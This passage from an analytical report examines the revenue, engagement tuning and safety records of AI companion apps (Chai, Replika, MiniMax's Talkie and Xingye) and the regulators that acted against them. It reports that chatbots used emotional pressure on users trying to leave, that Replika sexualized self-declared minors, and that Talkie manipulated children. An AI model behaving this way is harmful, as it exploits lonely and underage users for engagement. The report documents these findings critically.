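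Chai also depends on Apple and Google for new users. In October 2023 the app disappeared from both stores, according to PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* (2023). It returned to Apple's store about two weeks later, and the company gave no public reason. In July 2026 it was again going through Apple's review. Beauchamp told PR Newswire that the whole team had worked from 9am to 9pm on a Saturday to release a new safety system "as fast as possible". He didn't say that Apple had demanded it, but small companies don't usually work such long weekend hours without a deadline.

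Chai's clearest safety changes came after a widely reported death, a regulator's questions and probably an app-store review. One would expect this if earning money from engagement discourages safety. The main exception is the filter experiment, which Chai apparently ran to see whether safety would please users.

### How Chai's chatbots respond to goodbyes

The study of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues provides an outside check on the results of this training. It found that Chai had the lowest rate of emotional manipulation of the five commercial apps, which is surprising for a company that selects replies to keep users talking.

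The second label may explain the difference. If users tend to ask for a different reply when a character gets clingy, the reward model learns to score clingy replies lower. Chai may also have changed its methods in the intervening two years. Another possible explanation is that many people use Chai to write stories, and a character in a story may accept a goodbye more easily. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it observed only the replies.

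Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In one, the character implies that leaving will hurt it. In another, it presses the user with questions. In a third, it carries on as if the user had said nothing about leaving. A weak model could produce this third type by failing to recognize that the user wants to leave, so some of the apparent manipulation may be incompetence, though the effect on the user is much the same.

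The study's experiments also suggest a limit to what the second label can catch. The teaser about having one more thing to say kept people talking longest, yet it didn't raise their stated intention to quit. A reward model that predicts continued conversation would score such a teaser highly. Users who don't mind it have no reason to ask for another reply, so the second label wouldn't lower its score.

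Flourish, the public benefit corporation's app, gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. Its true rate is therefore probably below 1.5%, so its difference from Chai is not due to chance. The source of income is a weak explanation for that difference, because Chai and PolyBuzz both carried advertising, yet the gap between them was more than three times as wide as the gap between Chai and Flourish. A likelier explanation is what each company trains its model to do. A public benefit corporation is freer to choose this, but an ordinary company can also change it. A comparison of several wellness apps, some from ordinary companies, would show how much the legal form matters.

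### Engagement tuning and emotional dependence

Developers still tune chatbot characters in much the way Chai did in 2023. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes live tests for every model update, with two main measures of success. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people use the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among those who used it at all during the test:

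depth = total use ÷ number of people with any use

Depth can rise without anyone chatting more. Suppose 60 people use a chatbot for 10 minutes each and 40 people use it for an hour each, an average of 30 minutes. If an update drives away half of the light users, the average for those who remain is almost 39 minutes. Breadth would fall, so it is useful to report both measures. But even a rise in both doesn't show whether people are enjoying the product or finding it harder to stop.

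No company appears to have published an experiment on whether tuning a companion app for engagement makes its users more emotionally dependent. Retention isn't enough to measure dependence, because contented and dependent users both come back on day 30. A company could learn more by asking users at the start and end of a test how lonely they feel, how much time they spend with other people, and whether they have tried and failed to cut down. If the group with the engagement-tuned chatbot came back more often and also reported more loneliness and more failed attempts to cut down, the tuning would be doing harm. If they came back more often and were no worse off, the company would have a good defense.

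In 2023, Chai already had thousands of new users, random assignment and a 30-day follow-up, so it only needed to add the questionnaire to run such an experiment.

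## Replika: subscriptions, sexual roleplay and the Italian fine

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017, years before Character.AI or Chai existed. Each user gets one companion and chooses whether it should be a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. Luka makes most of its money from subscriptions and offers little free chat, so Replika is a useful test of whether a company takes better care of its users when they pay it directly.

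### What subscribers pay for

Replika's free version works like a trial. *Replika AI Companion*, a third-party listing based on the company's website in December 2026, lists around 100 free messages, a short voice call and a few "selfies" (generated pictures of the companion). Unlimited chat with full memory costs $79.99 a year, or $6.67 a month, and for $89.99 users get more call time and more selfies. According to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, the subscription also unlocks roleplay, customization, relationship modes that make the companion a partner rather than a friend, and exercises for coping with stress.

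Sacra estimates that Replika had about 2 million monthly active users in early 2024 and earned $24–30 million a year, or $1.00–1.25 per user per month. Character.AI had about 20 million users at the time but earned only $0.6 million a month from subscriptions, or three cents per user. Replika's total revenue was three to four times as high. If Replika's users cost as much in compute as Character.AI's did in 2026 (58 cents a month), Luka would have had money left for salaries, but voice calls and pictures probably make its users more expensive.

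The limit on free use explains much of this. It pushes people who like the app to pay, and it saves Luka from generating months of replies for people who will never pay. It also makes the average look better, because someone who stops at the limit soon drops out of the count of active users. The drawback, as Sacra notes, is that fewer people start.

Luka doesn't publish its number of subscribers. If all its revenue came from $79.99 yearly plans, it would have 300,000–375,000 subscribers, or 15–19% of monthly users, which is far above the usual rate for freemium apps. Sales of virtual currency would lower the subscriber estimate, and discounts would raise it. All these figures are weak, because Sacra doesn't say which year the revenue estimate is for, and it calls Replika "subscription-only" in one line but mentions the free app in another. Replika's revenue in 2026 could easily be half or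 double the estimate.

### How Luka removed sexual roleplay and brought it back

Romance was a large part of what Luka sold. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said that most subscribers had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the blog post *replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023). Kuyda also told Vice that the company noticed romantic use only in 2018, at first wanted to shut it down, and had never "positioned" Replika as an app for sexual roleplay, the gaming site TheGamer reports. Luka nevertheless charged for this use, and later told Italian officials that it had put all adult content behind a paywall.

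On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante had concluded from press reports and its own preliminary checks that Replika was giving children unsuitable replies. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so Luka blocked the app in Italy.

On February 12, Kuyda told users that new conversation filters were "here to stay" and were needed to keep Replika "a safe and secure platform for everyone". The filters ended sexual roleplay for paying adults around the world. The Italian order can't be the whole explanation. According to giovanh, features had started breaking in January, before the order. The Garante had also restricted the use of Italians' data, which didn't oblige Luka to change anything for adults in other countries. Luka may have expected trouble from other regulators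 or from the app stores, or it may have wanted for some time to end a use it found embarrassing.

Subscribers protested, and Luka partly gave way. By March 31, less than seven weeks after Kuyda's announcement, it had told the Garante that users active on February 1 could have sexual conversations but new users could not. The company's letters are in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that closed the case.

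Replika's filters affected paying customers, whereas most teenagers affected by Character.AI's safety changes were using a free product. Someone who had paid Luka in January for a year with a romantic partner found by mid-February that the chatbot rejected their advances. Luka already had the money, but it risked refunds and lost renewals. On the revenue estimate above, each 10% of its subscribers brought in $2.4–3 million a year, and most subscribers were in the relationships that the filters had disrupted.

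Restoring the feature only for existing users was commercially clever, because it kept the customers who were most likely to cancel, but it was an odd way to protect children. The Garante later found that before February 2023 Luka had asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Luka was therefore restoring sexual conversations to people who had joined without an age check and withholding them from those who joined after it had introduced one. The paywall would have kept out many of the children among the existing users, but not a teenager with access to a parent's card.

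Luka gave up revenue from new customers who wanted sexual roleplay, and this counts as safety investment. The amount is unknown because there is no public figure for how many of them would have subscribed.

### How users reacted

The change came without notice. On a Reddit forum where about 60,000 users discussed Replika, people described their companions as "lobotomized" and themselves as heartbroken, and some reported suicidal thoughts. Moderators pinned a post with contact details for suicide hotlines. The filters also affected people who had never wanted sexual content. TheGamer quotes a parent whose non-verbal autistic daughter noticed that her companion was behaving differently. The parent took the app away because the daughter "misses her friend" too much.

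The main attempt to measure the damage is a Harvard Business School working paper, which *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes. The researchers treated the update as a natural experiment. Forum users hadn't chosen when it would happen, so a sudden change in their posts afterwards was probably related to it. The share of posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% before the update to 0.65% after it, a statistically significant increase.

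That is a fivefold rise, from about one post in 770 to one in 154. *Alignment Is Not Enough* calls the study the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm mental health, which seems a little strong for the Reddit data. The share of posts could have risen because the same people felt worse or because different people were posting, and a crisis on a forum attracts the most upset users. The pinned hotline post may itself have prompted some of the discussion of mental health. Users who cancelled without much distress, or who were relieved, are largely missing. The result is good evidence that the update badly distressed some users, but it can't show what proportion of Replika's subscribers they were.

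Other research helps explain why a software update hurts this much. A study cited in *Alignment Is Not Enough* found that dependent users felt Replika had needs and emotions that they had to look after. When the companion changes, a user who believes this loses a source of comfort and may also feel that something has happened to someone in their care. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes how Arelí Rocha read several years of discussions on the subreddit, where users treat system updates as something to guide a partner through.

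A more recent study in the journal *Psychology & Marketing* covers over 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and a survey of 600 Americans who talk to its companions. According to *Близость по запросу* (Кулецкая, 2026), a radio column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, users who found their companion more caring and responsive rated their own well-being higher, but also worried more that they couldn't control the relationship. The survey can't show that the caring replies caused either result. But if they did, the same replies that sell subscriptions also increase the harm the company can do by changing the product.

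### Two groups of users, two kinds of harm

Some users protested when Luka restricted sexual roleplay, but others had been complaining about unwanted sexual behavior by Replika. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analyzed reviews containing such complaints. One reviewer said the companion had tried to "speak dirty" on their second day. Another wrote that in roleplay it "Continues sexualizing me even though I mention I am a minor". Only 23 reviews (2.9%) complained about the roleplay feature, so most of the unwanted behavior happened in ordinary chat.

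The strict filter helped these users, and children needed it urgently. But it was a loss for an adult who had spent a year in a romantic relationship with the app, and some described it as a bereavement. If companion apps were ranked by how much they block, the February update would count as progress and the March reversal as a step back, and the ranking would not reflect this harm.

The order and speed of the changes mattered at least as much as the filter itself. *Alignment Is Not Enough* lists what making the changes responsibly would have required: telling users that the product is designed to produce attachment, offering support before changing a companion's personality, limiting changes made without users' consent, and watching for dependence among vulnerable people. Most of this is sensible, and informing users costs almost nothing. The consent requirement is harder to accept, because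 a company that finds its chatbot encourages self-harm has to change it that day, and the users most attached to the old version may be the least likely to agree.

Luka could have blocked sexual content at once for new and possibly underage users, and given established adults some weeks' warning of any change, if it had known which users were adults. It had saved money by not paying for age checks earlier, but that decision became expensive in February, when it could not tell the two groups apart.

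Regulators face the same difficulty. Luka complied with the Garante's order by closing the app in Italy, so Italian adults lost their companions completely. This was a more abrupt change than any Luka made elsewhere.

### What the Garante found

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions, which covered privacy information, users' rights over their data, age checks and a way to report inappropriate replies. Luka had promised that Italian users would get no sexual content. It proposed a free version and a paid one with romance but no sex, and argued that the payment card would be an extra age check. In July it said it had met every condition.

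The final decision, dated April 10, 2025, mainly covers the app as it was on February 2, 2023. It finds three kinds of violation of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

The Italian fine partly concerned the legal basis for using people's data. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six grounds, such as consent or the need to fulfil a contract, and the company has to know which ground covers each use. Replika's privacy policy mentioned some grounds in general terms without linking them to specific uses, and gave none for using chats to develop the language model. The policy also failed to inform users properly. It was available only in English, didn't say how long data would be kept, and told children under 13 not to use the app without saying that it was for adults.

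The most important violation for safety was the lack of age checks. Luka said its mobile app had an age gate before the order, but the Garante found no age check at registration or later, and nothing that blocked users who said they were minors. Luka had run the app, supposedly for adults, for almost six years while doing almost nothing to keep children out.

The Garante also tested the safety features Luka had since built and found that at least one did not work.

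| What Luka said it had introduced by July 2023 | What the Garante found by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Registration only with an adult's date of birth | Users could later change it to a child's date of birth and keep their access |
| A 24-hour wait before a rejected minor could try again | A private browser window and another email address, even a made-up one, got around it |
| Language analysis to catch users who identify themselves as minors | It reacted only to unambiguous statements, and then asked the user to confirm being over 18 |
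| A button for reporting inappropriate replies | The button existed, but the Garante couldn't tell what happened to the reports |

A programmer could fix the first of these very quickly. A user who changes their age to 15 has given the app the best evidence it is ever likely to get that they are a minor, and acting on it would not inconvenience any adults. Inattention therefore seems a more likely explanation for the failure than a lack of money or a fear of losing adult customers. Luka didn't reply to the Garante's formal charges in February 2024 or ask for a hearing, which fits that explanation.

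### The fine and the appeal

The fine was €5 million, or $5.6 million according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). That is 19–23% of Sacra's estimate of Luka's annual revenue, or the price of 70,000 yearly subscriptions. The GDPR allows fines for such violations of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Four percent of Luka's revenue would be little more than $1 million, so the limit was €20 million, and the Garante imposed a quarter of it. A fine of that size hurts a company like Luka far more than a large one, and it probably exceeds what decent age checks would have cost in Italy, where Luka said it had a minimal share of its users.

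Luka has appealed. The Garante is withholding formal publication of the penalty until a court rules, which is presumably why the public text omits the calculation. In earlier letters, Luka had claimed to have a base in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge of the case. The Garante rejected this claim because Luka hadn't even supplied the Dutch company's name. Luka could still win its appeal. In March 2026 the Court of Rome upheld an appeal against the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI, according to the notice that now replaces Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) on its website. The notice doesn't give the court's reasons, so it is hard to know whether they would help Luka.

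The Garante also ordered Luka to fix the remaining faults within 30 days. In May 2025 it announced a new investigation into how the company trains its model, according to its press release *AI*. The new investigation may matter more, because the first case dealt only briefly with what the companion says to people. None of the violations in that case concerns emotional dependence or what Luka did to its adult users in February 2023. A company could avoid a similar fine by improving its age checks and privacy policy, without changing the rest of the product.

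### The complaint to the FTC

In January 2025 three American advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission about users' dependence on Replika, alleging that Luka's advertising and design were deceptive and broke US consumer protection law. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's summary, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Replika's ads promised relief from loneliness and other emotional problems without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research, and used testimonials from people who didn't exist. The groups also alleged that some ads were aimed at teenagers, whom the app officially excluded.

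The allegations about design are more relevant to the business model. Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that companions allegedly sent users blurred "romantic" images that led to a subscription offer when tapped. Companions also allegedly suggested upgrading at especially emotional or sexual points in a conversation. If this is accurate, the paywall that Luka had presented to the Garante as a way of keeping adult content from children also helped sell subscriptions by showing free users, including any children among them, that there was hidden content to unlock. It would also suggest that sexual content was still helping to sell subscriptions two years after Kuyda's announcement.

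Campaigners made these accusations, and one of them was also involved in litigation against Character.AI. Screenshots could prove the claims about blurred images and fake testimonials. The claim that human-like design deceives people into attachment is harder to establish, because most users know they are talking to software and become attached anyway.

Replika didn't respond to several requests for comment from TIME, which published Chow's story. Kuyda had answered similar criticism the year before by saying that a company can't account for everything people say in chat and that the technology had improved greatly. Luka itself decides when the app prompts users to pay, so her first point, though true, doesn't answer a complaint about that timing.

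The FTC doesn't have to act on such a complaint or say whether it is investigating. The inquiry it opened in September 2025 into seven companies' chatbots didn't include Luka.

### Whether paying customers got a more careful app

Replika's training looks healthier than Chai's in one respect. Luka told the Garante that it improved its model using users' reactions to individual replies, which include "love", "funny", "meaningless" and "offensive", and their ratings of whether a conversation left them happy, neutral or sad. A reply marked as offensive counts against the model even if an argument follows, whereas training a model only to prolong conversations, as Chai did with one of its models in 2023, would reward the reply because the argument made the conversation longer.

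But satisfaction is a poor measure of dependence. A lonely user may well press "love" when the companion declares its feelings, and a model trained on that reaction will declare them more often. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika's companions sped up relationships by giving presents and bringing up love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. In the study of goodbyes, Replika put emotional pressure on departing users more often than Chai did, even though Chai shows ads.

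Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that Replika's filters looked for words and patterns associated with self-harm. When they found one, the model would respond "appropriately", for example by offering self-help resources or changing the topic. Offering resources is a reasonable minimum, but changing the topic when someone has just mentioned hurting themselves is not obviously better than doing nothing, and the person might feel rebuffed. Luka also said that people reviewed the model's behavior and that the company was creating a trust and safety program, but it gave no staff numbers or budget. There is no public test of how well the filters work. Chai was adding a hotline message at about the same time, so Replika doesn't appear to have been far ahead.

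Age assurance gives the clearest comparison. Luka had less reason to avoid age checks than an advertising-funded company, because it loses little by turning away a child who would never subscribe. Yet according to the Garante, Luka introduced its first age check only under threat from a regulator. By 2025 it was somewhat ahead of Chai, which took no action even against the underage users it found. The Italian order explains that lead better than subscriptions do, because Luka had sold subscriptions for years without checking ages.

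Subscriptions changed which users the company listened to. Luka restored sexual roleplay for paying adults within weeks, while the users who had complained of harassment, many of whom were presumably on the free version, had much less leverage. A subscription business is therefore quick to restore features its customers miss. But a 14-year-old who isn't allowed on the app has no subscription to cancel, and an adult who is becoming dependent is unlikely to want to cancel.

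## MiniMax: a model developer with a companion app

Character.AI, Chai and Luka depend on their companion apps for nearly all their income. MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in December 2021, builds general AI models for language, video, speech and music, and sells programmers and businesses access to them. It also runs two companion apps, Talkie for users abroad and Xingye for users in China. If companion companies neglect safety because they need every user's time and money, MiniMax should have become more careful as its other businesses grew.

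MiniMax's finances are also easier to check than those of the other companies. The company listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on January 9, 2026, so it has to publish its accounts, and Ernst & Young audits the annual ones.

### What Talkie and Xingye earn

MiniMax reports Talkie and Xingye as a single product in its listing document for investors. In this table, monthly user figures are averages for the period, and paying users are those who bought something at least once during it.

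| | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | 14.7 million | 12.4 million | 20.1 million |
| Paying users | 585,500 | 489,100 | 1,390,400 |
| Advertising | $14.6 million | $9.9 million | $11.2 million |
| Subscriptions | $4.0 million | $2.9 million | $6.6 million |
| In-app purchases | $0.9 million | $0.7 million | $1.0 million |
| **All revenue** | **$19.5 million** | **$13.5 million** | **$18.8 million** |
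| Revenue per monthly user, per month | $0.11 | $0.12 | $0.10 |

Advertising brought in three-quarters of the revenue in 2024 and 60% in the first nine months of 2025. Subscription revenue more than doubled from the first nine months of 2024 to the same period in 2025, while advertising revenue grew by only 13%. The apps had 62% more users, so advertising revenue per user fell by 30%. The new users may have come mostly from countries where ads are cheap. Talkie was also missing from parts of Apple's App Store for the first six weeks of 2025.

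Few users pay, and most who do spend very little. The apps gained 51 million users in the first nine months of 2025, so the 1.39 million paying users were at most 2.7% of all users. Paying users spent an average of $5.44 each over the nine months, less than one month of Replika costs on a yearly plan.

MiniMax's ten cents per user per month is less than a quarter of what Character.AI earned per user in its best month. MiniMax can manage on so little partly because its replies are cheap to generate. Its cost of sales, which includes the computing needed to generate replies for all its products, was about $19 million in the first nine months of 2024. Even if Talkie and Xingye had accounted for all of that, each monthly user would have cost 17 cents a month, against 58 cents at Character.AI in 2026 (a figure that also includes training). Talkie's users may chat less, but a company that designs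 its own models can also tune them to run cheaply. Before marketing and salaries, MiniMax lost at most five cents a month on the average companion user in 2024.

### A smaller share of a larger company

MiniMax's total revenue was $30.5 million in 2024 and $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. Consumer products made up 71.1% of revenue in those nine months, but the companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, made up only 35.1%. Hailuo, a video-generation app, brought in 32.6%, and a general assistant and an audio tool supplied the rest of the consumer revenue.

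A year earlier, consumer products had made up 69.5% of revenue, and all of that consumer revenue came from Talkie and Xingye. Over the following year, the companion apps' share of revenue halved, while the consumer share hardly changed. Hailuo has only about a quarter as many users, but its paying users spent $56 each in those nine months.

Talkie and Xingye have continued to shrink as a share of MiniMax's revenue. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79.0 million for 2025. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives $116.6 million for the first half of 2026, with 63.4% of it from developers and businesses. According to *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally* (2026), a news summary based largely on a Reuters report, MiniMax stopped reporting chatbot revenue separately in 2026. If Talkie and Xingye kept earning at their 2025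 rate, they brought in about $12.5 million in those six months, or 11% of the total. Even if they earned twice as much, their share would have been 21%, down from 64% in 2024.

### Research, marketing and moderation

The accounts show what MiniMax spends on research and on finding users, but the income statement has no line for moderation or safety.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
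|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 | 116.6 |
| Research and development | 189.0 | 252.8 | 296.9 |
| Selling and distribution | 87.0 | 51.9 | 27.0 |
| Administration | 14.4 | 36.8 | 30.2 |
| Moderation and safety | no separate line | no separate line | no separate line |
| Adjusted net loss | 244.2 | 250.9 | 293.0 |

MiniMax must spend something on moderation, since Chinese law requires it. The cost is presumably spread over other lines, with classifiers under cost of sales and staff under administration or research. MiniMax had around 300 people in research and development when it prepared to list, and *MiniMax Group*, an encyclopedia entry, gives a total of 415 employees for 2025. That leaves about 115 people for everything else, including sales, finance, legal work and customer support for several products. An in-house safety team for Talkie and Xingye can't have been very large,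 though contractors may have added to it.

Marketing was a much bigger expense. In 2024, when nearly all of MiniMax's consumer revenue came from companions, the company spent $87 million on selling and distribution, more than four times what the companion apps earned. Talkie and Xingye gained 85.6 million new users that year. If the whole sum had gone on attracting them, each would have cost about a dollar. At 11 cents a month, a user would have had to stay for nine months to cover that. MiniMax cut this spending by 40% in 2025, and attributed the cut to "organic growth and user referrals". An app that grows through referrals needs users to like it enough to tell their friends, which gives the company a reason to make the characters appealing and perhaps also to avoid scandals.

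MiniMax spends far more on research than on anything else, but most of that money goes to general models. Both companion apps run on M2-her, which MiniMax updated in late 2025. The annual report describes the model as more natural and personalized, and ranks it first in the world in a test of conversations lasting 100 turns. Skill in long conversations is useful to someone writing a story, but a company would also want it in a companion app funded by advertising. The report's description of M2-her doesn't mention how it responds to a child or to someone in distress.

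### Attachment as a feature, harm as a legal risk

In describing its market to investors, MiniMax said that entertainment products would "tap into users' emotional and psychological needs" and grow through "emotionally resonant experiences". But in its list of risks, it warned that "adverse user behaviours" and misuse might cause, or lead others to allege, self-harm, suicide or "undue emotional dependence, particularly among minors".

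In the second account, users are mostly at fault, although MiniMax acknowledged elsewhere that its models might behave in unsafe ways. But a user who grows attached to a character that the company built to be emotionally responsive is hardly misusing the app.

In the same passage, MiniMax noted that other AI companies already faced suits over self-harm and suicide, and said that defending similar claims could require "increased spending on safety, compliance and customer support". It also said it had content review measures to identify and restrict material that governments prohibit, but couldn't guarantee catching all of it in time. The standard is therefore each country's law, and few countries outside China had laws on companion chatbots when MiniMax wrote this.

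Listing documents are supposed to dwell on risks, and lawyers write much of them, so the amount of detail is better evidence of what managers believe than the wording. Disney and other studios had sued MiniMax over characters in Hailuo's videos, and the company estimated its worst-case damages at $75 million, then explained over several paragraphs why it would never have to pay that much. It gave no such estimate for harm to Talkie's users. One obvious reason is that the studios had already sued and no family had, but the omission also fits the pattern at Character.AI and Chai, which gave harm to users serious attention once someone outside the company had made it expensive.

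### Removals from app stores

MiniMax's companion apps have disappeared from major app stores at least three times. The first app removed was Glow, which MiniMax offered in China. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, MiniMax withdrew Glow from several stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. Glow's product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users had suggestive or sexually explicit conversations with their companions. MiniMax launched Talkie abroad that June and Xingye in China in September, already knowing what many users wanted from such an app.

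In December 2024 Apple removed Talkie from its store in some countries for about two months. MiniMax told investors that Apple gave no reason and that, as far as it knew, the app was neither faulty nor illegal. While the app was unavailable, MiniMax changed some of its features "to enhance its risk management and user experience", and Apple accepted the new version in February 2025. The company didn't list the changes, but they were probably related to the removal.

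The removal hurt MiniMax less than one might expect. Talkie lost an average of 16,800 downloads a day, or about a million in all. The daily loss was around 7% of the new users the two apps had gained on an average day in 2024. Revenue may have fallen by a larger percentage, because iPhone owners in rich countries are worth more to advertisers.

The latest removal was in November 2026, when Apple withdrew Talkie worldwide. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found its characters insulting and emotionally manipulating children and exposing them to sexual content. The reporters gave Apple their findings on November 17, according to Sina's *AI 伴侣翻车！苹果全球下架 MiniMax 旗下 Talkie* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* that by the next day the app was gone from all 51 national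 stores that had carried it. Faisal adds that the investigation found company documents showing that MiniMax had designed the app to deepen users' emotional bonds. MiniMax did not respond to Caixin's questions about the removal, according to *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026).

Apple's decision affected only new iPhone users. Existing copies kept working, and Talkie remained available on Google Play and the web. *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally* says the app was rated 18+ in both stores, while Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, reports that the US version of Google Play still rated it suitable for teenagers. Both may be right, since ratings can differ between countries. But an adult rating means little when Talkie's own minimum age is 14 or 16, depending on the country, and users simply declare how old they are.

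### What China requires

China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services on December 27, 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final version on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15. The draft covered AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The final rules cover only ongoing emotional interaction and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools.

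*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, goes through the rules article by article. Several of them address dependence. A company may not pander to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or design its service to replace real social contact. If a user shows signs of addiction, the app has to point out that the content comes from an AI and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the app must stop promptly and may not try to keep them talking.

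The crisis duties require much more than a pop-up with a phone number. Users must register their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If someone seems extremely upset, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If their life appears to be at risk, the company must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. This might have saved somebody like Juliana Peralta, whose parents never heard from Character.AI. But an adult's private conversation could also lead to a call to a relative, so some people will say less to the chatbot.

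The rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other humanlike service. Companies must identify minors and move them to a restricted mode with time limits. In this mode, parents can receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

A company must also assess the safety of its service before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, which companies elsewhere rarely have to disclose. Provincial regulators review the reports every year.

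The fines are small compared with the apps' revenue. They run from about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to $30,000 when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. In 2025, Talkie and Xingye together earned $30,000 in less than 11 hours on average. The more serious penalty is an order to suspend new registrations or close the service. Chinese app stores also have to check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

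Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the rules treat emotional dependence as a risk in itself, whatever the chatbot says. This is probably the hardest part of the rules to enforce. A regulator can check whether a reminder appears after two hours, but it is much harder to decide when an affectionate character has become excessively pandering, since affection is largely what the user came for.

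### One company under two legal regimes

Xingye has to follow these rules, but Talkie almost certainly doesn't. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A MiniMax subsidiary in Singapore sells Talkie, and Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the rules reach offshore providers. MiniMax therefore offers similar products, running on the same model, under very different laws.

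| | What Chinese law requires of Xingye | What others have found at Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Identify minors and restrict what they can use | Users declare their own age |
| Minors and romance | No virtual partners | Characters sent minors sexualised messages |
| Leaving a chat | Stop promptly when the user asks | Emotional pressure in 57% of test farewells |
| Outside review | Safety assessment, with yearly checks by a regulator | App-store review and journalists' tests |

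(The figure for farewells comes from the 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues.)

The comparison is uneven because one column lists legal duties and the other lists observed behavior. Xingye may not do everything the law requires. In June 2025, Shanghai's regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, another Chinese companion app, over suggestive content that harmed minors. A fair test would be to send the same messages to both apps on the same day, from accounts with the same declared ages.

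Even so, Talkie's age check is some evidence of MiniMax's motives. Four months after the Chinese rules took effect, a child abroad could still get past it by entering a different birth year. By then, MiniMax had strong reason to have built a restricted mode for minors in China, and could have adapted it for Talkie at modest cost. Identifying minors abroad is harder, because Talkie's users live in many countries that lack a national system like China's for verifying identity online. But Character.AI had started using age estimation a year earlier, and MiniMax, which had far more money, could have done the same.

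The two countries' histories also differ in ways unrelated to these rules. Chinese law already banned pornography, and the Glow episode had taught MiniMax that it could lose its whole domestic audience, so Xingye was probably the more restrained app from the start. The best evidence on the new rules would be a comparison of Xingye's replies and its users' time on the app before and after July 15, 2026, with Talkie as a control. MiniMax must have the usage data, since the safety assessment requires it to report how long people use the service.

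### Whether other income eases the pressure

MiniMax doesn't need Talkie's money. It had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets in June 2026. In 2024, when companions mattered most to its revenue, they earned about a tenth of what the company spent on research. The $3 million safety team from the earlier example would cost about half a percent of MiniMax's research spending at the 2026 rate. A shortage of funds therefore can't explain weak age checks at MiniMax, though it might at Character.AI.

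If other income encouraged caution, Talkie should have become safer as its share of revenue fell from 64% to perhaps a tenth or a fifth. The investigation in November 2026 suggests it didn't, though it can't show whether the app was even worse in 2024. The documents about emotional bonds may also date from the years when companions provided most of the revenue.

New income might not change much. The staff who run Talkie presumably still answer for its growth, whatever the video team earns. Companion users are also worth something to MiniMax beyond what they pay, since MiniMax says in its listing document that users of its consumer products provide "valuable feedback, enabling rapid product iteration". And a product that earns a small share of revenue may get a small share of management's attention. With other sources of income, MiniMax can more easily give up some companion use, but it would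 also lose less if an app store removed Talkie, so it has less urgent reason to fix what put the app at risk.

China's largest technology companies responded differently. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance gave users only about ten days' notice before closing the custom characters in their general assistants, Qianwen and Doubao, on the day the rules took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature on June 30. None of them depended on the income, so closing the features was probably cheaper than complying. Users who had grown attached to a character suffered the same kind of sudden loss as Luka's customers in 2023. ByteDance still offered companions through a separate app, Maoxiang, and gave Doubao's users three months to move their data there.

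## Small romantic and sexual chatbot apps

Most companion apps belong to companies far smaller than MiniMax, and many sell romantic or sexual chats. Appfigures counted 214 romantic and adult chatbot apps that together took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026. Zeta, from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, led with $33 million, an average of $5.5 million a month, which is slightly more than Character.AI earned in its best month.

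Most of the others earn far less. If the top tenth took 89% of the revenue, as it did across all companion apps in Appfigures' 2025 count, the other 193 averaged about $15,500 a month each. That would roughly pay for one safety engineer, but it also has to cover app store fees, compute and advertising.

### What the store figures leave out

Like Appfigures' 2025 figures, the $162.8 million excludes anything users pay on a website. Character.AI's revenue gives a rough idea of how much this leaves out. *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* (Ariel, 2025) estimates that the company earned just over $1 million from app stores in August 2025, after fees. Based on the court papers, its subscription revenue that month was nearly $2 million, assuming it rose steadily between the two dates they give. Store fees could explain a little under half of the difference, and web payments are the most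 likely explanation for the rest.

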